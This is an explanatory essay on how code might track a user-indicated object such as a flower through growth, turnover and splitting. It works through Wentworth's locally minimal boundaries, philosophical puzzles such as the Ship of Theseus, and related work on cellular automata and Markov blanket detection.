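A poppy flower contains petals, the petals contain cells, and the flower is part of a plant, so the code may find several sensible boundaries close to the line the user drew. One commenter on *Pointing to a Flower* asked how the program would rule out that the user was pointing at a petal. Wentworth agreed that a petal is an object too. He expected a boundary around it to be locally minimal, meaning that any small change to the boundary would make the required summary larger. But that boundary wouldn't match the drawing, which goes around the whole flower.

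This is a good answer when the user draws carefully. But it always leaves the code with several objects to choose from, so the drawing has to be accurate enough to show which one the user meant.

### Halves, seats and missing cells

Wentworth thinks there are far fewer objects than shapes someone could draw. People can refer to the north half of a flower or to a cubic metre of air, but he says neither has a locally minimal boundary. As evidence, he points out that different cultures mostly recognise the same things as objects, and none has a word for the north half of a flower. He could imagine a culture having one, perhaps because that half gets more sun (as it would south of the equator). The north half would then matter to other things in a way the south half didn't. His definition could treat it as an object, but only for people interested in those other things.

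The commenter suggested two things that people recognise but the method might miss, "the mainland" and the seat of a chair made from one piece of plastic. Wentworth thought the mainland would count as an object but the seat might not. In an answer he called not yet fully thought out, he said people keep track of the seat by its place in the chair, which is an object. If the chair changes shape drastically, there may be no good answer to where the seat is.

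A programmer could use this idea by writing code that tracks the chair and stores the seat's position relative to it. The code could do the same for the north half of a flower by recording which part faced north at time zero. A bud is harder than a chair because its parts grow at different rates, so the code would need to track which part of the bud became which part of the bloom.

The commenter also said that the method would find objects people wouldn't, such as the flower without cell #13749788206. Wentworth accepted that the method finds many such objects, and noted that people once didn't recognise cells either. He said that if someone draws a boundary around the flower minus one cell, a person understands what it means to find that object again later.

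People could follow the flower minus one cell, but they could also follow the north half of the flower. If the gardener dabbed paint on the north half and then turned the pot, anyone could find the painted tissue a week later. The north half has no locally minimal boundary, so being able to follow an object doesn't show that it has one.

### Can the score rule out half a flower?

Wentworth doesn't calculate a score for half a flower. The toy garden, where each flower has 20 visible bits and 980 hidden ones, allows a rough test, but the results are inferred from his definition and are not his own claims.

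If all 1,000 bits are independent, half the flower needs only 10 bits and the whole needs 20, so the half scores better. The code could improve the score further by leaving out the remaining visible bits one at a time, until it followed only hidden bits and needed no summary. Only structure that the two halves share, such as a vein that crosses the cut, can rule out a half-flower.

Suppose, then, that we divide the toy flower into ten strips from north to south. Each strip has two visible bits and shares 15 hidden bits with the next strip. A boundary around the $k$ northernmost strips needs

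$$2k + 15 \text{ bits, for } k = 1, \dots, 9.$$

When all ten strips are inside, the boundary cuts through no veins and needs only the 20 visible bits.

| Strips inside the boundary | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in the summary | 0 | 17 | 25 | 31 | 33 | 20 |

The whole flower is now a local minimum, since leaving out one strip raises the count from 20 to 33. The north half is not, because leaving out another strip saves two bits. So with shared structure, Wentworth is right about halves, and he is probably right about petals too. A petal joins the flower at a narrow base where few veins cross, so a cut there should need a smaller summary than a cut slightly to either side.

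The test gives less support to his claim that code can correct a rough drawing by moving to the closest local minimum. The correction works if the user misses one strip. The boundary starts at 33 bits, and adding the missing strip reduces this by 13 bits, while dropping another strip reduces it by only two.

If the user misses two strips, the boundary starts with a score of 31 bits. Adding a strip raises the score to 33, while dropping one lowers it to 29. Code that only accepts lower scores would keep dropping strips until none of the flower was left. To find the flower, it would have to search for the minimum closest in shape to the drawing, even if the score rises on the way. It would also need a rule against empty boundaries, which always score zero.

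The test also assumes that the south half counts as far away from the north half. With Wentworth's three-metre gap, the south half would be "nearby", the shared veins would add almost nothing to the summary, and the test would not penalize the half-flower. The test works only if the gap is much thinner than the flower.

### What shared DNA does

DNA looks like the strongest link between the two halves of a flower, because nearly every cell has the same genome. Whether it helps depends on where else that genome occurs. This is again an inference from Wentworth's definition, and it assumes the observer doesn't already know the sequence.

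Suppose the poppy is in a vase and the rest of its plant is gone. A boundary around the whole flower leaves no copy of its genome outside, but a boundary around half of it leaves a copy in the other half, so the summary for the half has to include the entire genome. At two bits per letter, a genome of a billion letters adds two billion bits, which rules out the half more decisively than any other feature of the flower would.

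Suppose the poppy is still growing, with another flower on the same plant. Copies of the genome are then outside any boundary around the flower or a part of it, so the DNA adds the same two billion bits to the summaries for the whole flower, the north half and a petal, and no longer helps the code choose between them.

A boundary around the whole plant would avoid this problem, as long as no cutting from the plant grew elsewhere. But small improvements to the code couldn't lead to that boundary, because the benefit comes only when the last leaf is inside.

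Mutations might help a little. A flower grows from a small group of cells at the tip of a shoot, so its cells may share a few mutations that the rest of the plant lacks. A summary of half the flower would have to include those mutations, but a summary of the whole flower would not. That difference is only a handful of bits, so for a flower on its stalk, the veins and the arrangement of cells would have to provide nearly all of the distinction between the whole flower and half of it.

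### A billion nearly identical flowers

Even if the code rules out petals and halves, there are still many ways to draw a boundary around the whole flower. Philosophers call this the problem of the many, which Peter Unger introduced in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) illustrates it with David Lewis's example of a single cloud in a clear sky. The droplets thin out at the edge, so many different sets of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. If they all count, there are millions of clouds, but if each is ruled out because the others have an equal claim, there are none. Similarly, a poppy with 30 borderline cells gives $2^{30}$ candidate flowers, or more than a billion.

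Unger concluded that there are no clouds. Ned Markosian argues that it is a brute fact, with no further explanation, that some droplets make up an object and others don't. Lewis accepts that all the candidates are clouds, but says that people normally count almost identical things as one.

Lewis's answer suits a pointer best. Candidates that differ by a few cells give the same picture and nearly the same bounding box, so the code can return any of them. A user who only wants to find the flower can ignore the philosophical objection to Lewis, which is that people also know how to count strictly and still think there is only one cloud.

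Wentworth thinks an object can have a sharp boundary even when nobody knows exactly where it is. A commenter had called the boundaries people draw a "fuzzy fiction" that they fill in when they look more closely. Wentworth replied that people are often lazy about working out where a boundary goes, but that this doesn't make the object fuzzy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that any principle could select one set of droplets. A locally minimal boundary is a candidate for such a principle, but it probably can't decide every case. For example, collisions quickly erase any record of where a water molecule in a petal's pore has been, so including the molecule would hardly change the summary.

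Lewis saw that his answer doesn't cover candidates that differ a great deal. His example is a house with an attached garage. There is clearly one house, but it is unclear whether the garage is part of it, and the house with the garage is not almost identical to the house without it. It is similarly unclear whether a flower includes its stalk. The code can ignore a disagreement over 30 cells, but including ten centimetres of stalk would change the picture and the bounding box.

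### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". The linguist can't find out which by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at one of its stages.

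A drawing conveys more than a pointing finger, since a line around the whole rabbit rules out the possibility that only its left ear is meant. But a drawing can still be ambiguous. Suppose one rule follows the poppy, another follows every part the poppy had at time zero, and a third returns only the poppy's stage at time zero. All three would select the same particles at time zero. The stage rule would return an error at the next step. The other two would give the same result until the petals fell, and then only the rule for parts would include the petals on the soil.

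Quine argued that the linguist couldn't settle the matter by asking "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", because the linguist would first have to translate "the same". Wentworth has an easier task because he can define sameness by the length of the summary. His definition excludes the brief stage, since closing the boundary around a fresh poppy leaves all its hidden structure outside. But it also keeps fallen petals inside the boundary. In this case, it therefore answers Quine's question in favour of following the original parts, which most gardeners would reject.

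### When one thing becomes two

A drawing that is clear at time zero can become ambiguous later. One commenter asked which of the two cells is "the bacterium" after a bacterium divides. The commenter thought it odd to say that the bacterium no longer existed, and wanted the code to be able to report that one flower had become two. Wentworth replied that there would be several locally minimal boundaries consistent with the drawing, and that different ones would suit different questions.

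To allow for more than one match, the pointer would have to return a list of regions instead of one. The regions on the list may have very different scores. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* copies its genome of about 4.6 million letters, or 9.2 million bits, before dividing. If no relatives live nearby, a boundary that follows only one daughter leaves a copy of the genome outside, so the summary has to include all 9.2 million bits, which it wouldn't for a boundary around both daughters. After 30 rounds of division, the best-scoring boundary would enclose about a billion cells.

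Each daughter may still have a locally minimal boundary of its own, because a boundary that cuts through a cell does worse than one that goes around it. So Wentworth's reply is plausible, but a boundary around the whole family scores much better by his measure. That advantage would disappear if the bacterium already had relatives outside the boundary, because the genome would then be in every summary, as with two flowers on one plant.

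A cutting is a less even split. Suppose the gardener snips a shoot off the geranium and roots it in a second pot. The geranium had 1,000 hidden bits, and 100 of them were in the shoot. A boundary that stays with the old plant then needs 100 bits for hidden structure, while one that follows the cutting needs 900. Most people would say the old plant is the original geranium and the cutting is a new one. Few people would call the two plants one geranium, but a boundary around both pots needs no bits for hidden structure, so it scores best.

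The best boundary also depends on the drawing. If the user had drawn the line around only the shoot, the boundary that follows the cutting would be best.

### The ship and its planks

In the older version of the Ship of Theseus puzzle, the repaired ship is the only ship. Thomas Hobbes added someone who keeps the old planks and reassembles them in the same order, so that there are two ships. A commenter on *Pointing to a Flower* thought Wentworth's method implied that the repaired ship in the older version is still the same ship. The commenter was less sure about Hobbes's version, but thought the method implied that the old planks make a new ship.

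Wentworth answered that Hobbes's version has more than one admissible boundary. The old planks keep their internal structure, but they may fit together differently, since the nails may go into different places. Someone can leave the connections out of the summary and follow the planks if they treat everything that depends on those connections as "nearby". Counting some of those things as far away gives them a reason to follow the repaired ship instead.

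To illustrate how the choice might work, suppose the ship has 100 planks with 8 bits of grain in each, and another 200 bits describe how they fit together. The repairs preserve the fit but replace the grain. The builder of the second ship either fits the old planks together in a new way or reproduces the old fit exactly. The table counts only how much of the original structure the summary must include, assuming the grain and the fit both matter.

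| The boundary follows | New fit | Exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| the repaired ship | 800 bits | 1,000 bits |
| the old planks | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

By this count, the old planks are a much better continuation of the ship than the repaired hull. The older version of the story, in which the planks go onto a rubbish heap, has the same problem, because a boundary around the repaired ship still leaves 800 bits of grain outside until the planks rot. A flower's water can come and go because a water molecule takes no lasting pattern with it, but a plank takes its grain. Wentworth's answer to turnover therefore works only when the parts that leave are nearly featureless.

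He also says that if someone rebuilt the ship perfectly, down to the molecules, the method would unambiguously identify it as the same ship. An exact fit increases the old planks' lead over the repaired ship from 600 bits to 800. But the repaired ship still fits as well as before, and the boundary around both ships still scores best, so "unambiguously" is too strong unless the repaired ship is gone.

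Different questions could reverse the result. A sailor who wants to know which ship will handle as it always did cares about the hull and can ignore the grain, so the repaired ship is the better fit. A museum that wants timber from the time of Theseus cares about the planks. Choosing this way is sensible, but it requires the user to supply a question as well as a drawing, and in Wentworth's original puzzle the user can supply only the drawing.

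### What people say about the ship

A pointer should capture roughly the human notion of an object, so it matters whether people agree about the ship. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues asked 2,722 people in 22 countries. Participants read a story, in English or one of 17 translations, about a man called John who built a rowboat named Drifter thirty years ago. He has since replaced every plank, and last month he used the old planks to build a second boat to the same plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter and disagree about which boat it is. Participants had to side with one of the friends and then say how certain they were.

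The researchers left out 296 people who misunderstood which boat had the old planks. Of the other 2,426, 64% chose the repaired boat. The share ranged from 82% in Italy to 50% in Mongolia, except in Colombia, where the participants were indigenous Nasa people and 71% chose the boat made from the old planks. Both groups were equally sure of their answer, with an average certainty of about 79 out of 100. People who did better on a short test of careful thinking were more divided. Of those who got all three questions wrong, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those who got all three right.

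These results are awkward for anyone who wants the code to return one boat, because either choice would contradict hundreds of confident people. However, they don't show whether any single person feels pulled both ways, an objection raised in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* by Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues. People can disagree with each other even if none of them is puzzled.

Dranseika, in *Two Ships of Theseus*, tested this with five smaller studies of British and American participants, who could also answer "both" or "neither". "Both" was the most common answer in every study, chosen by 44% to 71%. So the ambiguity exists within individual people too, at least among English speakers, and a pointer that returned both boats would often match a person's answer.

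Dranseika then made the participants choose one boat. When the friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66% chose the repaired boat. When they wanted it for an exhibition in a maritime museum, the answers split evenly. The studies had only about a hundred people each, so the difference could partly be due to chance. But Wentworth's reply would lead us to expect such a difference, since the purpose changed while the boats stayed the same.

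### Exact copies

The commenter who wanted an "N/A" answer asked about a flower that goes through a *Star Trek* teleporter. If the machine destroys the flower and rebuilds it elsewhere, the rebuilt flower is the original by Wentworth's count, because a boundary that moves to it needs 20 bits in the toy garden, compared with 1,000 for one that stays behind.

If the machine builds the copy and leaves the original standing, the count can't determine which flower the boundary should follow. Unless the boundary encloses both, at least one flower with all 1,000 bits is outside it. A complete scan of the flower causes the same problem, even though the disk storing it is clearly not the flower, because a boundary that follows the flower leaves all 1,000 bits outside on the disk.

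*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from this problem. It studies cellular automata, grids of cells that update in steps by a fixed rule, usually one that depends only on neighbouring cells. Like the simulated garden, these worlds are deterministic and have no built-in objects. Doubrovinski measures the information in a pattern by the length of the shortest program that can produce it, rather than by probabilities. If two patterns are exact copies, a very short program turns either one into the other, and no measure of their contents alone can distinguish them.

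His solution is to change one of them. If someone cuts a petal off one poppy, its exact copy keeps all its petals. In a simulation, the test works as follows:

1. Replace the contents of a region with some other contents, $\delta$, and leave everything else alone.
2. Run the simulation to a later time and look at what a target region now contains, $v^\delta$.
3. Find the length of the shortest program that recovers $\delta$ from $v^\delta$, given the rule and the unchanged surroundings, $z$.
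4. Do this for every possible $\delta$.

The original region "transmits" to the target region $W$ if

$$K(W \mid z) \le k \quad\text{and}\quad K(\delta \mid z, v^\delta) \le k,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program and $k$ is a chosen limit in bits. The right-hand condition has to hold for at least three-quarters of the possible replacements. If the target region instead reveals at most $k$ bits about at least three-quarters of them, the two regions are "separated". Exact copies count as different individuals if they are separated from each other.

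The test has to include these changes because two worlds can look identical and still differ in this respect. Doubrovinski gives an example in which each cell holds two bits. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under another, the first bit stays put and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. If the first bits contain two copies of a pattern and the second bits are all zero, both worlds stand still forever, and someone who only watches sees no difference. But if someone changes the second bits in the left-hand copy, the change reaches the right-hand copy only under the rule that moves the second bits.

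The left-hand condition limits the length of the program that locates $W$. Traces of the original pattern may end up in cells scattered all over the grid, and without this limit someone could collect those cells one by one and call the collection a descendant. Wentworth's penalty for complicated boundaries has a similar purpose. Doubrovinski also requires a descendant to be connected and close to the smallest possible size. The size limit should rule out the boundary that follows every particle that has ever touched the flower.

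Connectedness rules out what he calls chimeras, which combine the east half of one copy with the west half of another. A chimera is as big as the original, a short program can find it, and it contains all the original's information, so only the gap between its halves distinguishes it from the original.

### Individuals that split and merge

Doubrovinski works out one case in detail, in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A pattern in a square 100 cells wide spreads outwards in four directions. By step 100, the four moving squares are separated, so a change to one never reaches another. The original pattern can still be recovered exactly from any one square, though the square's contents are usually scrambled. At steps 128, 256, 512 and so on, each square contains a perfect copy of the original.

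The result is a family tree with one individual at the start and four from step 100 onwards. Any limit $k$ from some fixed constant up to nearly 10,000 bits gives the same tree. The paper doesn't calculate the constant, and a pattern four cells wide has only 16 bits, so the theorem may not apply to something that small.

In general, an individual is a group of histories between which changes can pass. It splits when changes to one part stop reaching the other, and two individuals merge when changes start to pass between them. Grafting one rose onto another's roots might be an example of merging. If the two later separate, the family tree has a loop. Doubrovinski defines such loops but leaves open the problem of building an automaton that provably has one.

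For Hobbes's ship, this gives one ship that splits into two, with neither singled out as the original. Before the repairs, a change to the ship would show up in at least one of the later ships, and both descend from it. Afterwards, a change to the old planks affects only the ship built from them, and a change to the repaired hull affects only that hull. Doubrovinski holds that there is no answer beyond this history to which ship is "the" original. Wentworth's admissible boundaries and the family tree both leave the choice to the person asking, but the family tree also shows when the choice first arises.

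According to the paper's declaration on AI use, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. Doubrovinski supplied several of the main ideas and directed the revisions. The perfect copies are easy to check by hand or with a short program, but other mathematicians need to read the more general theorems carefully.

The method doesn't determine whether the user meant the petal or the flower. It considers every starting region, so it returns both wholes and the parts inside them, each with its own descendants. Doubrovinski suggests preferring regions that pass on their own changes in full while changes just outside them have little effect. This criterion favours no region over any other of the same shape under the odd-neighbours rule. He thinks a better test would need a world with membranes that repair themselves, which he has not yet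 built.

A real flower would also fail the test in its current form, because nearly all replacements would destroy it. If a programmer filled the poppy's outline with randomly arranged atoms, they would become a hot puddle or a cloud of gas, and by the next day nobody could recover the arrangement from any small region of the garden. The programmer could allow only replacements that leave a working flower, but would then need to know which arrangements of atoms make one.

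## Has an object been tracked this way in a simulation?

Nobody seems to have published a simulation that tracks an object by Wentworth's method. The closest work is in cellular automata, artificial life and the physics of living things. Researchers in these fields mostly want code that finds objects without a user pointing to one, but several of their methods must handle objects that move and whose parts are replaced, as a pointer to a flower must.

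### The wave test

*Pointing to a Flower* ends by proposing a wave as a less demanding test that covers all four of Wentworth's requirements. A wave passes through different particles as it travels, so it combines turnover with motion. It can also change shape, for instance when it hits an obstacle or loses energy, and the programmer can simulate it with or without similar waves nearby.

Wentworth asked his readers whether the test was fair. One replied that a wave was a good choice in many ways but perhaps too clean, because it might not raise the question of whether the user meant the flower or a petal. Deep-water waves do raise that kind of question. Each crest moves about twice as fast as its group of waves, so crests appear at the back of the group, move through it and vanish at the front. If a user drew a line around one crest, it would be unclear whether the code should follow the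 crest or the group.

A row of beads carrying a pulse 20 beads long shows what the test would measure. Each bead in the pulse is up or down at random, and the rest are level. The pulse moves one bead to the right at every step without changing, so after 20 steps it contains none of its original beads. A boundary that moves with the pulse needs no summary, since nothing outside depends on what is inside. A boundary that stays put needs 20 bits, and one that trails five beads behind needs five. So the method follows the pulse correctly even though every bead in it has been replaced.

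Unlike two flowers, two pulses of the simplest kind of wave can pass through each other, with their heights adding where they overlap. If a second pulse comes from the other direction, a boundary that switched to it after the crossing would need 40 bits, so the method stays with the first. But when the pulses coincide, all 20 beads belong to both. A boundary that includes these beads needs 20 bits about the second pulse, and one that skips them needs 20 bits about the first, so the bit count gives no reason to prefer either.

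The pulse was easy to follow because it had random detail. A smooth ripple has only a height, a width and a speed, so the method would have little detail to track it by, as with the water droplet. The result of a wave test would therefore depend heavily on which wave the programmer chose.

### Gliders and shifting structures

The best-known moving object in a simulated world is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells stay in place and are either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Gliders are not part of these rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. At each step two of them die and two cells next to them come to life, and after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. After 12 steps the glider is entirely outside the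 three-by-three square it started in.

Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, uses the glider to show a gap in theories of abstraction that start from a fixed set of variables and look for a summary of them. If the variables are cells, no small fixed set works, because the glider soon leaves it. He tried defining the glider as a property of the whole grid, but reports that this "got very clunky very fast". For example, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with its edges joined, a glider can be in 10,000 places, facing four ways, at four stages of its cycle. A definition over the whole grid would need 160,000 separate cases, and nothing in the list would explain why they are all the same object.

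The same problem occurs with ordinary objects. A dog doesn't have a fixed number of cells, and the light-sensitive cells in an eye receive light from different things whenever the head turns. Ruthenis explains that methods for learning structure usually assume that the structure stays fixed across many samples. Here it changes from one sample to the next. Wentworth's boundary is more flexible, because it can contain different cells at different steps. But calculating its summary requires many possible runs, and the glider might be anywhere in them, so the same problem arises.

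The proposed repair is to learn which abstractions tend to occur together. Ruthenis imagines a computer with unlimited power that has worked out a probability for every combination of abstractions a simple, orderly universe might contain. For example, a dog seen at one moment would be likely to be there at the next. The code could use these probabilities to choose ways of transforming the data, such as shifting or rotating it, until a familiar pattern appeared. Image-recognition networks already have a limited version of this, since they can recognise a dog anywhere in a picture.

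This search would find a glider wherever it went, but it relies on a calculation that nobody can perform. Ruthenis admits that the general task is impossible, because for any two things, some transformation turns one into the other. He relies on the probabilities to rule out the silly transformations, and was still asking readers how to formalise the idea. The search would also identify only the kind of object, so it could find one glider at step zero and a different one at step 100 and still count as a success.

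One commenter suggested deducing the right transformation from whatever stands out. With a single glider in an empty world, the code could run 1,000 steps and collect every cell that changed. This would find the glider's trail, a stripe four cells wide and about 250 long. The trail contains about a thousand cells, while the glider has only five at a time, but the commenter thought similar steps could narrow it down. In a crowded world, the trails would cross, and the code would have to work out which glider went which way.

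### Highlighting an object and following it

Other researchers have built filters that make gliders visible in the history of a cellular automaton. One of them, by Lizier and colleagues (2008), uses local transfer entropy. For a cell $x$ with a neighbour $y$, this is

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{past of } x,\; y_t)}{p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{past of } x)}.$$

The score measures how much the neighbour improves a prediction of the cell's next value beyond what the cell's own past gives. In a quiet background the past is enough, so the score is near zero. Suppose a cell has a 1% chance of coming to life given only its own past, and an approaching glider next to it raises this to 80%. If the cell does come to life, the score is 6.3 bits. Gliders therefore show up as bright streaks of high transfer, even though the filter isn't given their shape in advance.

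A streak alone does not provide a pointer to a particular object. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, observes that these filters can highlight gliders but don't determine the identity of a glider that comes out of a collision. The filters pick out structures at each time step separately, so someone still has to match them from one step to the next. This matching usually works, as it did for the droplets, until similar objects meet.

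Biehl therefore scores whole patterns in space and time. A pattern here is a set of particular values at particular places and steps, which need not be the same places at each step. It counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. In symbols, let $x$ be the pattern and $\pi$ a way of dividing it into two or more parts $x_b$. The score is

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi}\; \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)},$$

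and the pattern is an entity if $\iota(x)$ is above zero. The fraction compares the probability of the whole pattern with what it would be if the parts were independent. Taking the minimum means that the pattern has to hold together however someone divides it.

Suppose a glider appears at a given place and step in one of every million histories, and survives the next four steps 99% of the time. The glider and its later position then occur together about a million times as often as by chance, which gives about 20 bits for that division. Two unrelated gliders score zero as a pair, so the pair isn't an entity.

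Biehl's own examples are much smaller. The simplest has two independent bits that never change. A pattern that includes values of both bits scores zero, because the two can be separated without loss. A pattern with the value of only one bit, at two or more times, scores one bit. The entities are therefore parts of the history of a single bit, which seems right. But over ten steps, each bit has 1,013 such patterns, including one with only its values at steps two and seven, and all of them have the same score.

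A theorem in the thesis identifies certain ways of dividing an entire history into non-overlapping blocks, each of which is an entity. For the two bits, one of these divisions has exactly two blocks, each the complete history of one bit. A user could then point at a bit at step zero, and the code would return the block that contains it. The thesis's definition of an entity seems well suited to this use, at least in a world this simple, though the thesis isn't about users who point.

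The definition can handle growth as long as early stages make later ones more probable, as a bud makes a bloom in the same spot much more likely a week later. It can also handle turnover, since a pattern can pass from some variables to others. Unlikely changes are harder to handle. If a bit has a 1% chance of flipping, a pattern in which it stays the same scores 0.99 bits, and one in which it flips scores −5.6. The bit before the flip and the bit after it therefore count as separate entities, although most people would call it one bit that changed.

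The number of calculations grows extremely fast with the size of the pattern. A glider's five live cells over four steps make a pattern of 20 values, which can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways. Biehl accepts that the method isn't feasible for large systems without significant approximations.

### Labels that can change

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents a method that can handle larger systems. It uses the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which defines a thing as something with a Markov blanket. The method allows the blanket to move, whereas blankets in this theory had usually kept the same parts forever. Critics had objected to fixed blankets because flames and living creatures keep replacing their matter.

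This leaves far too many blankets. In a row of elements that affect only their neighbours, even one element at one moment has a blanket, made up of three elements at the step before, three at the step after and the two beside it. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a second principle, which is to prefer the blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

Their model has three groups of coarse variables: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the inside of the object. (Wentworth used a capital $Z$ for the noisy gap outside his flower, which is unrelated.) The groups change according to

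$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f_s(s,b) + \eta_s, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = f_b(s,b,z) + \eta_b, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = f_z(b,z) + \eta_z,$$

where each $\eta$ is separate random noise. The environment's equation doesn't contain $z$, and the inside's equation doesn't contain $s$, so the two can affect each other only through the boundary. In the version that Beck and Ramstead ran, the functions are linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}.$$

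The two zeros keep the inside and the environment apart.

Each small element $i$, such as a particle or a point on a fuse, also has a label $\omega_i$ at every step. The label determines which group of coarse variables explains what the element is doing. If $y_i$ is the list of measurements for that element, then

$$y_i = C_{\omega_i} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + D_{\omega_i} + \text{noise},$$

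where the matrix $C$ for "inside" uses only $z$, the one for "boundary" uses only $b$, and the one for "environment" uses only $s$. Labels can change from one step to the next, but an element can't go straight from the environment to the inside:

| Label now | Environment next | Boundary next | Inside next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inside | No | Yes | Yes |

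This seems sensible for a flower. A water molecule entering from the stalk would have to count as part of the boundary for at least one step, so the model would need a boundary across the stalk as well as around the petals. The model also allows several objects, each with its own boundary and inside. With 11 objects there are 23 labels, including one for the shared environment.

The program has to find the labels, the coarse variables and the rules all at once, starting only from the measurements. It does so in stages:

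1. Using its current estimate of the coarse variables, it calculates the probability of each label for every element at every step. It uses the whole run, including what happens later.
2. Using those labels, it estimates the coarse variables again, and it alternates between these two stages until the answers settle.
3. It then updates its estimate of the rules, such as the entries of $A$ and $C$, moving only half of the way towards the new values.
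4. It repeats all of this 50 times.

Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times for each experiment and kept the run with the best score. The score is a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. It rises when the model fits the data better and falls when the model is needlessly complex. Wentworth didn't specify the weight $\lambda$ of the penalty for complicated boundaries, but here the Bayesian calculation determines how to weigh complexity against fit. The programmer still chooses the form of the model and the maximum number of coarse variables it can use.

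### Four experiments

The first experiment simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes a knock from one end to the other. The cradle had five balls, and each run began with up to three of them pulled aside. An older method with a fixed blanket always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. Beck and Ramstead's program most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. A ball counted as boundary only briefly, around a collision, so the boundary was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary between a moving ball on the left and one on the right.

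Both solutions are reasonable descriptions of the cradle. But in the first, the object on the left disappears and reappears on the right, because the label follows the motion rather than the ball. If someone drew a line around the left-hand ball to track it, this solution would identify the right-hand ball as the same object half a swing later.

The burning fuse simulation seems to be the closest anyone has come to the wave test, since a flame moving along a fuse is a travelling wave. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points along the fuse and 800 moments in time for each. Some flames moved steadily, others surged or slowed, and some went out.

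In the best-scoring solution, the label "inside" followed the flame, with a boundary in front of it and another behind. The environment included both burned and unburned fuse, which look different, so the model could give one label several "roles", each with its own link to the measurements. It had 12 roles available and typically used about seven. In the example Beck and Ramstead show, the flame goes out after roughly 120 time units and the object disappears from the labels, which is what Wentworth wanted the code to report for a rotted flower.

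This is a success with an object that moves and changes its material, because the flame burns entirely new fuel as it goes. However, some runs settled on the burned part of the fuse as the object, though these had lower scores. Also, the coarse variables inside the flame mostly recorded how much heat it was giving off, while the environment's variables were the best guide to where it was.

The Lorenz attractor is a standard example of chaos. A single point circles one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. This point, with its three coordinates, was the only element the program had to label. The program labelled it as object near the left lobe, environment near the right lobe, and boundary in between. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as one object that changes identity when it crosses between two phases. That may be a useful description of the motion, but a pointer would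 have to pick out the same point on both sides.

The simulated cell is the example most like a flower. It was made in Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on their distance. A random soup of particles gathers into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating structures like tiny tails. The tracking program could use up to 11 objects and found five: the original soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with tails, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus.

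A person would probably count the membrane as one object that changed form, and the nucleus as another, but the program gave each a new object label when its form changed. If it treated a poppy this way, the bud and the bloom would be different objects, and the pointer would lose the flower on Wednesday. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching labels, from nucleus to organelle to membrane and back.

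These results follow from what the method is designed to do. Beck and Ramstead define types of object by how their boundaries behave, so two objects with the same boundary behaviour belong to the same type. A change in an object's behaviour is a good reason to assign it a new type, but doesn't make it a new individual. None of the four experiments includes two look-alike objects that the program has to track separately.

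They also say the program can't predict reliably. Its linear rules treat anything nonlinear as noise. Because the version they ran doesn't connect label changes to what the boundary is doing, the labels soon become equally likely when no new measurements arrive. The program could therefore work on a finished simulation, but it couldn't track a flower through a long gap in the data.

### Follow-up and criticism

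Little published work seems to have built on the algorithm. In one extension, *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), Possati objects that the original finds whichever boundary best fits the data, with no guidance about what the boundary is for. Possati's version subtracts a penalty from the score whenever the result breaks one of the user's requirements, such as a target temperature for the outside of a cup. The penalty for a requirement grows while the result keeps breaking it.

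Possati tested this on simulated cups of 30 points each, over 50 time steps. With the same data for a double-walled cup, the requirements for an espresso cup usually gave a boundary of three points, and those for a travel mug gave 21. When he gradually raised the temperature target in another test, the boundary stayed at two points up to 76°C and jumped to 11 at 80°C. He presents these runs as an illustration of the theory, not as evidence that it works on real objects.

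This lets the user state a purpose, which Wentworth's reply about the Ship of Theseus seemed to require. But it also shows how much a purpose can override the data. A user who wants to know where a cup is would not expect the answer to change by 18 points out of 30 when they switch from espresso to tea on the train. The simulation also scores each point by its average over time, so it drops the moving labels that made the original useful for tracking.

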